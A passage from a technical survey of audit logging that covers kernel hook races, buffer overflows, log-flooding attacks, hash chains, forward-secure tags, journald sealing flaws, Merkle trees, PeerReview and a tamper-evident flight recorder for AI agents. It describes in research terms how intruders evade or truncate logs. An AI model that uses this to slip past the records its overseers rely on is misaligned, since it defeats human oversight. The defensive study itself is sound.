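Even inside the kernel, a hook's position affects whether its record is accurate. When a program asks to open a file, it often passes the memory address of the file's name instead of the name. A hook at the start of the system call reads the name from that address, and the kernel then reads it again. If another part of the program changes the name between the two reads, the recorder logs a harmless file while the kernel opens a different one. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14, or 69%, accept at least one such address. The address leads to a file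 name or file handle in 96 of these calls and to a network address in 8.

Houssel and colleagues prefer Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks, which sit deeper in the kernel, at the points where it decides whether to permit an operation. By then the kernel has made its own copy of the name, so this trick is much harder. But nobody has shown that these hooks cover everything. Earlier researchers, whom they cite, checked Linux 4.3 and found no hook on several routes by which data can pass between processes. Linux has since added only some of the missing hooks.

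### Inserting the logging automatically

Application hooks have the most meaningful entries but depend on developers remembering to add them. Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues avoid this problem with an algorithm that rewrites a program so that it logs what the rule requires. The algorithm handles rules of the form "log a call to function *f* if the program has already called *g*₁, …, *g*ₙ and certain conditions hold". In the hospital rule, *f* is the function that reads a file and the only *g* is the function that breaks the glass. The algorithm makes two changes:

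1. At the start of each function that the rule mentions, it inserts a command that stores the fact that the program called the function, with the time and the arguments.
2. At the start of *f*, it inserts another command, which tests whether the rule and the stored facts together imply that this call must be logged. If they do, the command writes an entry. Otherwise it does nothing.

On Dr Okafor's evening, the program writes no entry for the read at 21:02 because it has stored no override. It stores one at 21:05, and this override and the new read at 21:07 together satisfy the logging rule, so the program writes an entry. Because the program uses the logging rule itself as its test, it writes entries exactly when the rule requires them.

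The paper proves that the rewritten program behaves like the original apart from the logging. It also proves that the resulting log is sound and complete for every program, every rule of this form and every finite trace.

The proof applies to a small model language in which writing an entry always succeeds, so it does not cover full disks or power cuts. The guarantee also depends on the compiler, rewriting tool and runtime environment being correct.

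The OpenMRS case study shows that the method can work on a large existing program. An administrator writes the rule separately from the code, and the tool inserts the logging into the compiled Java program. A logic engine determines which calls to log, and the entries go into a database. The paper reports no measurements of speed or missed entries.

The case study also shows where practice departs from the proof. The logic engine runs in a separate thread so that users don't have to wait for it. A read can therefore finish before its entry is in the database, and a crash in between could lose the entry. The design lets a hospital prevent this by blocking each operation until the entry is stored. The inserted code runs only when someone uses the application's own functions, so a direct database query would leave no entry.

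*Correct Audit Logging in Concurrent Systems with Negative Triggers* (Amir-Mohammadian, 2021) extends the guarantee to systems whose parts run at the same time and to rules that depend on an event not having happened. For example, a hospital could require a log entry whenever a user reads a patient's record without first recording the patient's consent.

### What common settings leave out

A recorder can capture everything its rule requires and still miss an attack. *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) compares the system calls in each of 164 publicly available Linux kernel exploits, written over about 15 years, with the calls that seven common sets of audit rules require Linux to log. Five sets came from security standards, one from Microsoft Defender for Linux and one from earlier academic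 work.

| Audit rules | Average share of an exploit's calls logged | Exploits with no call logged |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE | 14.7% | 60 (37%) |
| NISPOM | 12.4% | 77 (47%) |
| DSS | 10.0% | 122 (74%) |
| OSPP | 9.8% | 77 (47%) |
| STIG | 9.8% | 77 (47%) |
| Microsoft Defender | 10.2% | 80 (49%) |
| Earlier academic work | 15.4% | 11 (7%) |

Under five of the seven sets, more than 40% of the exploits would have left no trace in the log. The exploits were demonstrations that weren't written to avoid the log, so a careful attacker could presumably avoid it more often. The comparison covers only the exploit itself, so an intruder's earlier steps, such as logging in or downloading the exploit, might still appear.

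Because the exploits used 146 different system calls between them, Gandhi and colleagues conclude that a recorder should log every system call. Administrators have had good reason not to do this, because the overhead can be high. In Gandhi and colleagues' tests, setting Linux's standard audit system to log every call produced an overhead of up to 261% on Memcached, a program that keeps data in memory for fast access. Memcached made over 66,000 system calls per second on each processor core, and a 60-second test produced 2.2 GiB of logs. Much of the overhead arose because the audit system wrote entries as long text strings and sent them all through one shared buffer.

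The recorder OmniLog writes short entries and gives each core its own buffer. It logs every system call with an average overhead of 3.2% on Arm processors and 3.6% on x86 processors. At this level, overhead is no longer a convincing reason to leave most system calls out of the recording rules, though someone still has to store and search the logs.

### When events outpace the recorder

Even with good rules and well-placed hooks, a recorder can lose entries because it can't store them fast enough. Bansal, Kandikuppa and colleagues (2022), in *Ellipsis*, describe how this happens in Linux's standard audit system:

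1. A program makes a system call, and a hook in the kernel compares the call with the audit rules.
2. If a rule matches, the kernel puts an entry in a buffer in memory.
3. The program carries on without waiting for the entry to reach the disk.
4. Separate background programs take entries out of the buffer and store them whenever the processor has time to run them.
5. If entries arrive faster than these programs remove them, the buffer fills up, and the kernel discards new entries until there is room.

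Suppose the buffer can hold *B* entries, *a* entries arrive each second and the background programs remove *r* each second. If *a* is greater than *r*, an empty buffer fills after *B*/(*a* − *r*) seconds, and the recorder then loses a fraction 1 − *r*/*a* of new entries. With room for 50,000 entries, 10,000 arrivals a second and 8,000 removals a second, the buffer fills in 25 seconds, and the recorder then loses 20% of new entries. Doubling the buffer delays the first loss to 50 seconds but does not reduce the share lost afterwards.

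Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, measured such losses in three widely used recorders and in NoDrop, a recorder of their own. For 30 seconds, a script ran one process on each processor core that made system calls as fast as it could. These are the shares of events lost on physical machines:

| Recorder | 1 core | 32 cores | 32 cores, largest possible buffer |
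|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Audit | Nearly all | Nearly all | 99.4% |
| Sysdig | 33% | 98.9% | 88.1% |
| LTTng | 0% | About 60% | 52.1% |
| NoDrop | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

Sysdig and LTTng did worse on the larger machine because a single thread was collecting events from 32 cores. The buffers used up to 768 MB per core, and larger ones crashed the machine.

An attacker can cause this overload deliberately, without administrator privileges. Jiang and colleagues ran two websites on one server. Twenty simulated visitors kept the first site busy for a few minutes, and the attacker then broke into the second through a security flaw. With Sysdig or Linux Audit running, none of the 120 attempts left a record of the attacker's connection. With LTTng, 107 of 120 left no record. NoDrop recorded the connection every time.

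Ordinary work can also overflow a buffer. Bansal and colleagues ran the autopilot software of a four-rotor drone on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, with flight sensors attached. They used Linux Audit to log only the autopilot's system calls and set the buffer to 50,000 entries, about six times the default. They didn't set it higher because larger values crashed the system. Linux Audit lost entries at every speed they tested above 100 control cycles per second. A typical cycle makes 14 logged calls, so at 400 cycles per second the main control task alone generates about 5,600 entries a second. The buffer was almost full for most of the run.

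These results are several years old, and newer recorders can do much better. In 2026 Houssel and colleagues tested five recorders that researchers had built for *provenance graphs*, which show which processes and files influenced which others. They generated a known number of events, such as 50,000 new processes, and counted how many appeared in each recorder's output. One recorder, eAudit, lost no events in any test, with an overhead of 5.9% for network activity and 12% for file activity. The other four, CamFlow, ProvBPF, ConProv and SPADE, lost 90 to 100% in most tests, though CamFlow lost none in the test with new processes.

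The four recorders with heavy losses also build the graph as they run, while eAudit writes only a compact stream of events and leaves the graph for later. This is a reason to keep the recorder simple and do the analysis elsewhere. The figures count missing events regardless of cause, so they don't show how much of the loss came from full buffers. Studies also define loss differently. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), for instance, measures the share of log data discarded.

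*WOOTdroid* (2026) reports that a recorder of the same general type as eAudit is also workable on Android, where older tracing tools lose entries under load without reporting it. Overflow is therefore avoidable, but an investigator can't assume that it didn't happen on a particular machine. It would help if every recorder logged the number of entries it had dropped, because a gap of known size is much easier to reason about than an unreported one.

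### Recording less on purpose

Engineers can also prevent overflow by producing fewer entries. Most methods of doing this lose some information, which matters more for evidence than for performance monitoring, the purpose many of them were designed for.

*Sampling* keeps a random share of events, which works well for estimating how busy a server is but badly for finding out who did what. If the hospital logged one read in ten, the chance that all three of Dr Okafor's reads after the override went unrecorded would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. An empty log would be very weak evidence that nobody read the files. Periodic snapshots can also miss events. A recorder that compares the files on a disk every hour will miss a file that an intruder creates and deletes between two snapshots.

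*Filtering* keeps only chosen kinds of events, and it adds less overhead the earlier it happens. When Houssel and colleagues recorded new processes in one of two identical containers (isolated environments that share a kernel), the overhead was 0.45% if they filtered before the recorder's code ran, 0.85% if they filtered inside that code, and 1.66% if they collected everything and filtered afterwards. But only the last method keeps events that an investigator may later turn out to need.

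*Log reduction* replaces many entries with fewer. Ellipsis, a recorder by Bansal and colleagues, does this for machines that do repetitive work, such as drones. Before a drone goes into service, engineers run its software and store the usual sequences of system calls as templates, along with how long each sequence should take. In flight, Ellipsis holds the entries for each cycle until it can compare them with the templates. If a cycle matches, it writes one entry naming the template. If anything differs, including the timing, it writes all the entries in full.

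In the drone experiment, Ellipsis lost no entries and shrank the log by 80%. A version that also merges consecutive matches shrank it by 93%. On a program that analyses video, the reduction ranged from 81% to 98%, depending on the settings. The method keeps most of what an investigator would want, because unusual behaviour still gets a full record. But it discards the exact time of each call in a normal cycle, and an attacker whose actions fit a template would leave only the entry for normal behaviour.

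Ellipsis works because comparing a sequence with a few templates is fast. More general methods can be too slow to help. When Jiang and colleagues built a reduction algorithm called CPR into Sysdig, it removed more than 70% of the entries but could process only about 2,000 events per second on each core, while a single busy program easily generated 100,000.

*Overwriting* keeps the log at a fixed size by replacing the oldest entries with new ones, as cockpit voice recorders do. This suits accidents, where the last minutes matter most and the recording stops soon afterwards. It suits break-ins much less, because the entries that show how the intruder got in are overwritten first. Losing even a few entries can spoil an investigation. *WOOTdroid* gives the example of a suspicious program on a phone. If the entry for one network connection is missing, the log no longer links the program to the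 server it contacted.

### Writing the record before acting

If a system acts before it writes the record, a crash between the two steps leaves the action unrecorded. Systems that need complete logs therefore write the record first, even though a crash can then leave an entry for an action that never took place. An investigator can check such an entry but would have no reason to look for a missing one.

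Recording an action before it happens risks a false entry, but careful wording can avoid this. The entry should read "about to send email", and a second entry should give the result. If the second entry is missing, the investigator knows that the outcome is uncertain. Wu and Zhang's model handles this with the status check, whose record may truthfully state that the outcome is still unknown. Such a record satisfies the duty to report a status but not the duty to report the final result.

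Kernel recorders also need to observe both the request and the decision. A hook at the start of a system call captures a request that the kernel may later refuse, so most recorders need another hook at the end to capture the decision. Houssel and colleagues found that adding the second hook raised the overhead of file creation from 7.0% to 10.0% for one type of hook. A recorder that uses the LSM interfaces can avoid the extra hook by running after all the other security checks, when the kernel has already decided to permit the operation.

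Writing the entry first also helps only if the entry survives the crash. An entry in ordinary memory is lost when the power fails, so the strictest version of the rule makes the system wait until the entry is on a disk. That can be very slow. Memcached makes a system call about every 15 microseconds on each core. If every call also had to wait a hypothetical 100 microseconds for a disk, the calls would be about 115 microseconds apart, and Memcached would run at about 13% of its normal speed. For an AI agent that sends an email every few seconds, the same delay would be negligible.

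As a compromise, OmniLog copies each entry to memory that the operating system can't reach before letting the system call proceed. More privileged software then moves entries to the disk in the background and saves any that remain if the machine resets. Gandhi and colleagues chose this design because every write to a disk or network has a fixed setup overhead, however short the entry. They cite an earlier recorder, HardLog, which waits for protected storage but can practically do so for only 11 types of system call.

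Designers must also decide what happens when the system can't write the record, perhaps because the disk is full or the network is down. A *fail-closed* system refuses to act, while a *fail-open* system acts anyway and leaves a gap in the log. It makes sense to choose separately for each kind of action. A bank can usually delay a transfer until its log is working again, but a drone can't stop controlling its motors, and a hospital shouldn't keep an emergency doctor from a patient's file because logging has failed.

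Attackers can exploit either choice. They can flood a fail-open recorder's log and then act unrecorded, as in the experiment with two websites. If the recorder makes programs wait instead, the flood slows other programs down. Jiang and colleagues tested a version of Sysdig that pauses a program whenever its buffer is full. When they flooded it through one website, the other's performance fell by as much as 83.7%, even though the operating system had reserved processor time for each site.

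NoDrop reduces this conflict by giving each thread (a sequence of instructions that a program runs) its own buffer. When the buffer fills, that thread must stop and empty it, so a program that floods the log mainly slows itself down. The average overhead was 6.58% compared with Linux without a recorder. NoDrop doesn't lose entries under heavy load, but a sudden power cut could still erase the most recent ones, because NoDrop writes each entry after the system call has run and keeps it in memory until the buffer is full or the thread ends.

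### Two gaps in Microsoft's logs

In September 2024 Microsoft lost some of the security logs it collects for business customers. In a notice to them, published by Business Insider, Microsoft blamed "a bug in one of Microsoft's internal monitoring agents" for failures to upload log data between 2 and 19 September. These agents are background programs, not AI agents. After a later review, quoted by CISO2CISO, Microsoft extended the period to 3 October for some services.

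The affected products included Entra, which handles sign-ins, and Sentinel, which companies use to detect attacks. According to BeyondMachines' *Microsoft reports losing part of its enterprise customers' security logs*, an update meant to fix a limit in the logging service introduced the bug. John Sheehan, a Microsoft vice president, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had reversed the change and informed every affected customer.

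Microsoft's notice added that the fault had not interrupted any service that customers use. The services failed open, so people could still sign in while some of the records of their sign-ins were lost. A customer who searched the September log for a stolen account and found nothing could not tell whether the thief had stayed away or the entry was missing. Because only some entries were lost, the log would also have looked normal.

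The gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a company's documents, was harder to notice. Zack Korman found it on 4 July 2025, as he describes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. Copilot sometimes opened a file and returned its contents without the audit log showing the access. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, a user only had to ask Copilot to summarize a document without linking to it. An employee who planned to take confidential files to a competitor could have read them this way without the log showing which ones.

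Accounts differ on what was missing. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes file access without any log entries. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that the entries existed but were incomplete, and heise online reports that Copilot produced an empty one. If the latter two are right, the log included each conversation but not the file accessed. Comparing the number of conversations with the number of entries would have missed the gap, so a test for completeness also has to check the fields inside each entry.

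Microsoft reportedly rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on 17 August 2025, but did not notify customers, according to the AI Incident Database. A company relying on Copilot logs from before that date would therefore have had to learn from the press that they might be incomplete.

Similar problems have appeared since. In March 2026 Datadog Security Labs reported that changes to certain settings in Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents, did not produce the log entries that Microsoft had promised in its documentation. Customers' own settings can also create gaps. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) lists five places where an administrator must configure Microsoft 365 logging. One commonly used table of these logs covers only about 40% of the recorded activity by default, and nothing in the data indicates that the rest is missing.

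## Detecting altered, deleted and cut-off records

A log that was sound and complete when it was written can be misleading by the time an investigator reads it. *VCAUSE* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that 72% of security analysts have encountered log tampering. Cryptographic methods can reveal that a log has been changed and sometimes where. The simplest ones miss some kinds of tampering, especially the removal of the newest entries, so practical systems combine several methods.

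### Hash chains

A hash chain gives each entry *e*ᵢ a hash that also depends on every earlier entry:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ || *e*ᵢ)

H is the hash function, || joins two pieces of data end to end, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value, such as a string of zeros. Suppose the hospital's recorder stores four entries from Dr Okafor's evening. The hashes here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| *i* | Entry | Stored hash |
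|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21:05 Okafor breaks the glass | 9f2c |
| 2 | 21:07 Okafor reads patient 40 | 41b8 |
| 3 | 21:09 Okafor reads patient 41 | e07d |
| 4 | 21:12 Okafor reads patient 58 | 5a36 |

An auditor recomputes each hash from the previous hash and the entry's text. If someone changes "40" to "14" in entry 2, the result is different, say c713 instead of 41b8. If the forger also replaces the stored hash with c713, entry 3 fails the check, because the recorder computed its hash, e07d, from 41b8. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because e07d doesn't follow from entry 1's hash, 9f2c.

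However, deleting entry 4 and its hash leaves three entries with three correct hashes. The shortened log passes the check and contains no evidence that a fourth entry existed.

A more careful forger can change entry 2 and then recompute all the later hashes. The formula needs no secret, so the forged log also passes, but its newest hash will no longer be 5a36. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, argues that finding two different logs with the same newest hash would require defeating the hash function. The proof works backwards from the newest hash. If that hash is the same in both logs, the last step either had the same inputs in both or had different inputs that produced the same hash. If the inputs were the same, the last entries match and so do the hashes before them, so the same argument applies one step earlier. Since the logs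 differ somewhere, at some step two different inputs must have produced the same hash.

An auditor who wrote down "5a36" at 21:13 could therefore detect any of these changes, including the missing last entry. Without that note, the auditor could use the chain to detect only careless tampering.

### Keys that the recorder erases

If nobody else holds the newest hash, detecting forgery requires a secret that the forger lacks. Tagging every entry with a MAC under one secret key works only until an intruder takes over the machine, because the intruder can then read the key from memory and tag anything.

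Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described a solution in 1997, and Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a similar one in 1999. The recorder uses each key once:

1. The recorder and the auditor start with the same key *K*₁, and the auditor keeps a copy on another machine.
2. The recorder tags entry *i* with *t*ᵢ = MAC(*K*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ).
3. It computes the next key, *K*ᵢ₊₁ = F(*K*ᵢ), where F is a one-way function, meaning that nobody can in practice compute its input from its output.
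4. It erases *K*ᵢ.

An intruder who takes over after entry 4 finds only *K*₅. To change entry 2 undetected, they would need *K*₂, which no longer exists on the machine and can't be computed from *K*₅. Cryptographers call this property *forward security*. The auditor can still compute every key from *K*₁ and check every tag.

This scheme protects only entries from before the break-in. The intruder can compute *K*₆ and all later keys, so a valid tag on a later entry is no evidence that the entry is true. The auditor may not know when the break-in happened, and so may not know which tags to trust.

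The method also depends on every copy of the old keys being erased, and a backup or virtual machine snapshot could still contain one. Dörre and Ottenhues note in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald* that secure erasure is a research topic of its own.

Checking can also be slow. To verify only the ten-millionth entry, an auditor must first apply F almost ten million times. Marson and Poettering designed "seekable" keys to avoid this (*Practical Secure Logging*, 2013). The auditor can use an extra secret to compute any key in the sequence directly, while the recorder can only move forward one key at a time.

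### Cutting off the end

Separate tags do not prevent truncation. An intruder can delete entries 3 and 4 along with their tags, and the tags on entries 1 and 2 remain valid.

One remedy is to combine the tags. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, proposed forward-secure tags that the recorder merges into one as it goes. In a simple version, the recorder keeps a single running tag:

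*T*ᵢ = *T*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ MAC(*K*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ)

The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which combines two strings of bits so that combining the result with either string gives back the other. The recorder overwrites *T*₃ with *T*₄ and doesn't store the separate tags. To remove entry 4, an intruder would have to present *T*₃, which equals *T*₄ ⊕ MAC(*K*₄, *e*₄). They have *T*₄ and the text of the entry, but not *K*₄, which the recorder has erased.

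A single running tag shows that someone changed the log but not where. Storing a copy of the running tag after every entry would show where, but an intruder could then cut the log at any point without detection by presenting the copy stored there. KennyLoggings, an earlier system, has this weakness.

Another remedy is to write a tagged entry at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened. If these entries are due every 15 minutes and stop at 13:45, an auditor at 15:00 knows something is missing. A third remedy is to send the newest hash or the number of entries to another party, who can then say how long the log should be.

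### Nitro

Nitro, the recorder described in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, keeps a running tag and occasionally stores a copy of it, encrypted with a single-use mask that the recorder then erases. An intruder can't recover an old tag from these copies, but the auditor can recompute them all. The log is unaltered up to the last copy that matches.

Nitro runs inside the Linux kernel using eBPF, a technology that lets the kernel run small programs after checking that they are safe. It tags each entry immediately, because an attacker may gain administrator privileges moments after making the system calls that the log should expose. Tagging takes time, and several design choices reduce the delay:

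- Each processor core has its own key and running tag, so cores don't wait for each other.
- Entries are short. In a test that simulates a mail server, they averaged 24 bytes, compared with 850 bytes for Linux's standard audit program.
- Tagged entries can wait in memory, since an intruder can't alter them there without detection. Nitro therefore moves data less often.

Because each core has its own key, the tags fix the order of entries from one core but not the order between cores. Investigators have to rely on timestamps to order entries from different cores.

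The researchers tested Nitro on virtual machines with 36 logical cores and 300 GB of memory, running each experiment 30 times. Compared with earlier systems, it performed 10 to 25 times better in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better with ordinary software such as Firefox. QuickLog2, the fastest earlier tamper-evident system, had used between 16% and 895% extra processor time. The researchers also measured how much log data each system lost in seven stress tests with 16 threads:

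| System | Tamper-evident? | Log data lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 30.9–98.0% |
| eAudit with Nitro's tagging method added | Yes | 9.8–52.1% |
| eAudit | No | 0–4.9% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0–2.2% |

The 31% to 98% loss that the paper's introduction attributes to "other logging systems" is QuickLog2's alone. QuickLog2 builds on Linux's standard audit system, which loses many entries under load even without cryptography, so the comparison with eAudit is more informative. Adding tags to eAudit raised its losses sharply, while Nitro lost slightly less than untagged eAudit. A recorder can therefore be tamper-evident without making its records less complete, provided that engineers design it around tamper evidence. The tags can't be used to detect these losses, because an entry dropped before tagging never enters the calculation.

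### Three flaws in journald

A sound cryptographic method can still fail if the program that checks the log omits a test. Almost every modern Linux distribution includes journald, the logging program of the systemd software suite. Since 2012 journald has offered *log sealing*, an optional form of forward security. By default it changes its key every 15 minutes and tags the entries from each period together. An intruder who breaks in at 14:07 finds the key for 14:00 to 14:15 and can change anything written since 14:00. The tamper window is therefore up to 15 minutes long, but earlier entries should be safe.

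Dörre and Ottenhues found three ways to defeat log sealing, none of which required breaking the cryptography:

- The verification program rejected entries that were too new for their key, but not entries that were too old. The intruder could remove the seals from the morning's entries, rewrite the entries and seal them again with the 14:00 key.
- journald wrote no seal for a period without entries, so the verification program had to accept gaps. An intruder could cut off the end of the log and let logging resume, as if the machine had been quiet.
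- journald's files contain indexes for showing selected entries, such as those from one service. The seals don't cover these indexes, and the verification program checked them only partly. An intruder could hide entries from such a view while leaving them in the file.

In the first two cases, the forged log passed verification. In the third, an administrator could successfully verify the log and then fail to see the entry that mattered.

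Version 255 of systemd, released in December 2023, fixed the first flaw and most of the second. But if journald stops and restarts during the last completed period before a break-in, the intruder can still cut off what journald wrote in that period after the stop. Dörre and Ottenhues also wrote a patch for the third flaw, but do not list it among those that systemd adopted. They proved that their own corrected design is secure, in the sense that anyone who could secretly alter a completed period could also forge a MAC. Because they modeled the log as a simple list, the proof doesn't cover the indexes.

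The new verification program should also expose the first attack in older logs, because even the old journald never sealed old entries with a new key. It can't rule out truncation in those logs, because the old version also left gaps during quiet periods.

The developers apparently denied that any of the findings was a vulnerability, according to a note repeated by SUSE, which publishes a Linux distribution. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-31437 Detail* marks the index flaw as "Disputed". SUSE scores the truncation flaw at only 2.3 and lists high privileges as a requirement for the attack. For most software flaws, that requirement is a good reason for a low score. But log sealing is meant to protect the log from attackers who already have those privileges, so an investigator should take the flaw more seriously than the score suggests.

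### Merkle trees

Checking one entry against the newest hash of a chain requires all the later entries. This is slow for a long log, and it would show a patient's lawyer entries about other patients. A *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, combines hashes in pairs instead. For the hospital's four entries, let *l*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ). Then

*a* = H(*l*₁ || *l*₂)
*b* = H(*l*₃ || *l*₄)
root = H(*a* || *b*)

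Suppose the lawyer already has the root from a source they trust. The hospital can then use an *inclusion proof* to show that entry 3 is in the log. It supplies the entry, *l*₄ and *a*. The lawyer computes *l*₃ from the entry, then *b*, then the root, and compares the result with the trusted root.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 2²⁰ entries, or about a million, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a hash chain, proving an entry in the middle of the same log would require about half a million later entries. The lawyer doesn't see the other entries, but might be able to guess a short one and check the guess against its hash. The hospital can prevent this by adding a random value to each entry before hashing it.

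A *consistency proof* shows that a log has only grown since an earlier date. Suppose an auditor saved the root, H(*a* || *l*₃), when the hospital's log had three entries. With four entries, the root is H(*a* || H(*l*₃ || *l*₄)). The hospital supplies *a*, *l*₃ and *l*₄, and the auditor checks that *a* and *l*₃ give the old root and that all three values give the new one. If the hospital had replaced entry 2 since then, it could not in practice find values that pass both checks. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of website certificates, has used both kinds of proof since 2013.

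In *Accountability of Things*, Koisser and Sadeghi (2023) adapt the tree to smart devices by giving every possible timestamp its own place. An hour has 3.6 million milliseconds, so a tree with 22 levels has enough places. Most places are empty, and the proofs can leave out empty branches. Each device sends the hash and time of every entry to a trusted "notary", such as the manufacturer or a regulator. After an hour, the notary builds the tree and can discard everything except the root and some check data, about 8 KB per device. The check data is enough to locate later tampering to within a second.

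Other devices can request an inclusion proof from the notary as a receipt. If a factory robot hands over a faulty part and the robot's owner later deletes the log entry for the handover, the owner of the next machine can use the receipt to prove that the entry existed.

### Who holds the newest hash

Like any other hash, a root is useful only if the log keeper could not have replaced it. Forward-secure keys don't remove this problem if the hospital keeps the starting key.

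The log keeper can also maintain two logs. Suppose a company's AI agent sends four emails, and the company shows its customer a log with all four but shows a regulator a log with only three. Each log has correct hashes and a valid signature. Researchers call this *equivocation*, or a fork. Kao uses "non-equivocation" for the result that two different logs can't share a newest hash, but that result doesn't prevent this deception, because the company's two logs have different newest hashes. The deception works as long as nobody compares them.

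If the customer and the regulator compare notes and find different signed roots for the same number of entries, the two signatures prove that the company signed two versions of the log. If the roots cover different numbers of entries, the customer and the regulator can ask for a consistency proof, which the company won't be able to produce for a forked log.

A more reliable method is to deposit every root with an *outside holder*, a party the log keeper doesn't control, where all readers can look it up. The outside holder doesn't need to see the log, so it can be a newspaper. From 1995, the timestamping company Surety printed a weekly hash in the classified pages of *The New York Times*. To change a record afterwards without detection, Surety would have had to replace the copies of the newspaper in libraries.

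### When the parties distrust each other

PeerReview, which Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kouznetsov and Peter Druschel presented in 2007, makes the parties outside holders for each other. Suppose a hospital's computer sends test orders to a laboratory's computer, and neither organisation trusts the other:

1. The hospital's computer adds the order to its hash-chained log. It sends the order with a signed copy of its newest hash.
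2. The laboratory's computer adds the order to its own log and returns an acknowledgement with its own signed newest hash.
3. Each side forwards the signed hashes it receives to other participants who have the job of auditing the sender.
4. The auditors ask for the sender's log and check that all its signed hashes fit on one chain. If two of them don't, they prove that the sender has rewritten or forked its log.
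5. The auditors run a reference copy of the sender's software on the inputs in the log. If its outputs differ from the logged ones, the sender's computer did not follow the agreed program.

The laboratory can't later deny receiving the order, because the hospital holds its signed acknowledgement. If the laboratory never acknowledges the order or refuses to hand over its log, the auditors list the laboratory as suspected. They don't treat this as proof, since a network fault can look the same.

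PeerReview guarantees that nobcan produce valid proof of misbehaviour against an honest participant, and that honest participants will eventually expose or suspect any participant whose misbehaviour affects the messages they receive, provided that every participant has at least one honest auditor. Its main limit is that the replay does not check whether the inputs are true. If a technician types in a false test result, the laboratory's software will process it correctly and the audit will not detect the error. PeerReview also requires software that always gives the same output for the same input, so the log must include any random choices.

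### A flight recorder for AI agents

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype for AI agents that combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and an outside holder. Each entry records the action the model proposed, the automatic checks and human approval it received, what ran and what changed. It also identifies the sources the agent had read, the versions of the code and any other agent that delegated the task.

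The recorder chains the entries and builds a Merkle tree for every 100 of them. It then links each tree's root *M*ₜ to the previous batch:

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ || *R*ₜ₋₁)

It publishes *R*ₜ, which is 32 bytes long, on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two, and counted how often each set of protections detected it:

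| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forked log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. Even so, the test overstates how well the chain detects changes. The simulated attacker evidently didn't recompute the later hashes, since doing so would have hidden changes at every position in an unpublished chain. The Merkle result likewise assumes that the attacker can't replace the stored tree.

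Recording an entry took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log. The main expense is publication. Publishing after every 100 events would cost an estimated $6,885 for 100,000 events on the Ethereum blockchain, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one event per second, this schedule leaves entries exposed for up to 100 seconds. Publishing after every 10 events shortens the exposure to 10 seconds but costs ten times as much on either network.

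A blockchain isn't always necessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider protected storage sufficient for internal audits, and see the advantage of a blockchain in disputes between organisations that did not agree in advance on an outside holder. If two parties have made such an agreement, a public log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler.

The paper also lists what the recorder does not guarantee:

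- It can't record actions that bypass it, and nobody can tell from the log alone that someone has suppressed an event within a batch. Completeness is an explicit "non-goal" of the design.
- Entries written after an intruder takes over the machine may be false.
- If the stored entries are lost, the published root proves only that a log existed.
- It doesn't capture the model's internal workings or communication outside the recorded tools.
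- If the blockchain is unavailable, the agent carries on and its entries stay exposed for longer.
- The operator can delay publication on purpose, so somebody has to watch for late roots.

### Proving that an answer leaves nothing out

Investigators usually query a log instead of reading all of it, often through a cloud service that stores logs from many machines. An inclusion proof can show that every entry in the result is genuine, but not that the service returned every relevant entry. Some entries might be missing because the service lost them, deleted them to save space, or hid them to help an attacker.

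Song and colleagues address this with vCause, a system for provenance graphs. Suppose an email attachment *d* starts a program *p*, which writes a file *f*, and an investigator asks what led to *f*. In vCause, each item in the graph has a digest that covers everything leading to it:

- D(*d*) = H(nothing), because nothing in the graph led to *d*
- D(*p*) = H("*d* started *p*" || D(*d*))
- D(*f*) = H("*p* wrote *f*" || D(*p*))

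The monitored computer regularly puts the digests into a Merkle tree and sends the cloud service a signed root. If the service leaves *d* out of its answer, the investigator calculates the wrong value for D(*p*) and therefore for D(*f*), which no longer matches the signed root. The service can't forge a matching set of digests without breaking the hash function or the signature. The signature also covers the time, so the investigator can tell if the service has answered from an old version of the graph.

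The investigator must first find the right starting point, such as the version of *f* that existed at 14:00. vCause keeps a separate tree of versions for each file or program, sorted by time, and one large tree covering all of them. A proof from these trees can also show that no matching item exists, so the service can't falsely claim that nothing was found.

Questions about consequences are harder because the causes of *f* are fixed once *p* has written it, but its consequences can keep growing as other programs read it. A new event could require updating the digests of a huge number of earlier items. vCause avoids this by dividing the graph into small pieces, each with its own digest.

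vCause processed 25 million events in about two minutes and produced a proof for an answer with 100,000 items in 49 milliseconds. It added less than 1% to the running time of programs on the monitored computers. The paper's abstract gives the overhead in the cloud as 3.36%, but that figure applies only to questions about consequences. For questions about causes, which investigators ask when they want to know how an intruder got in, it was 8.92%.

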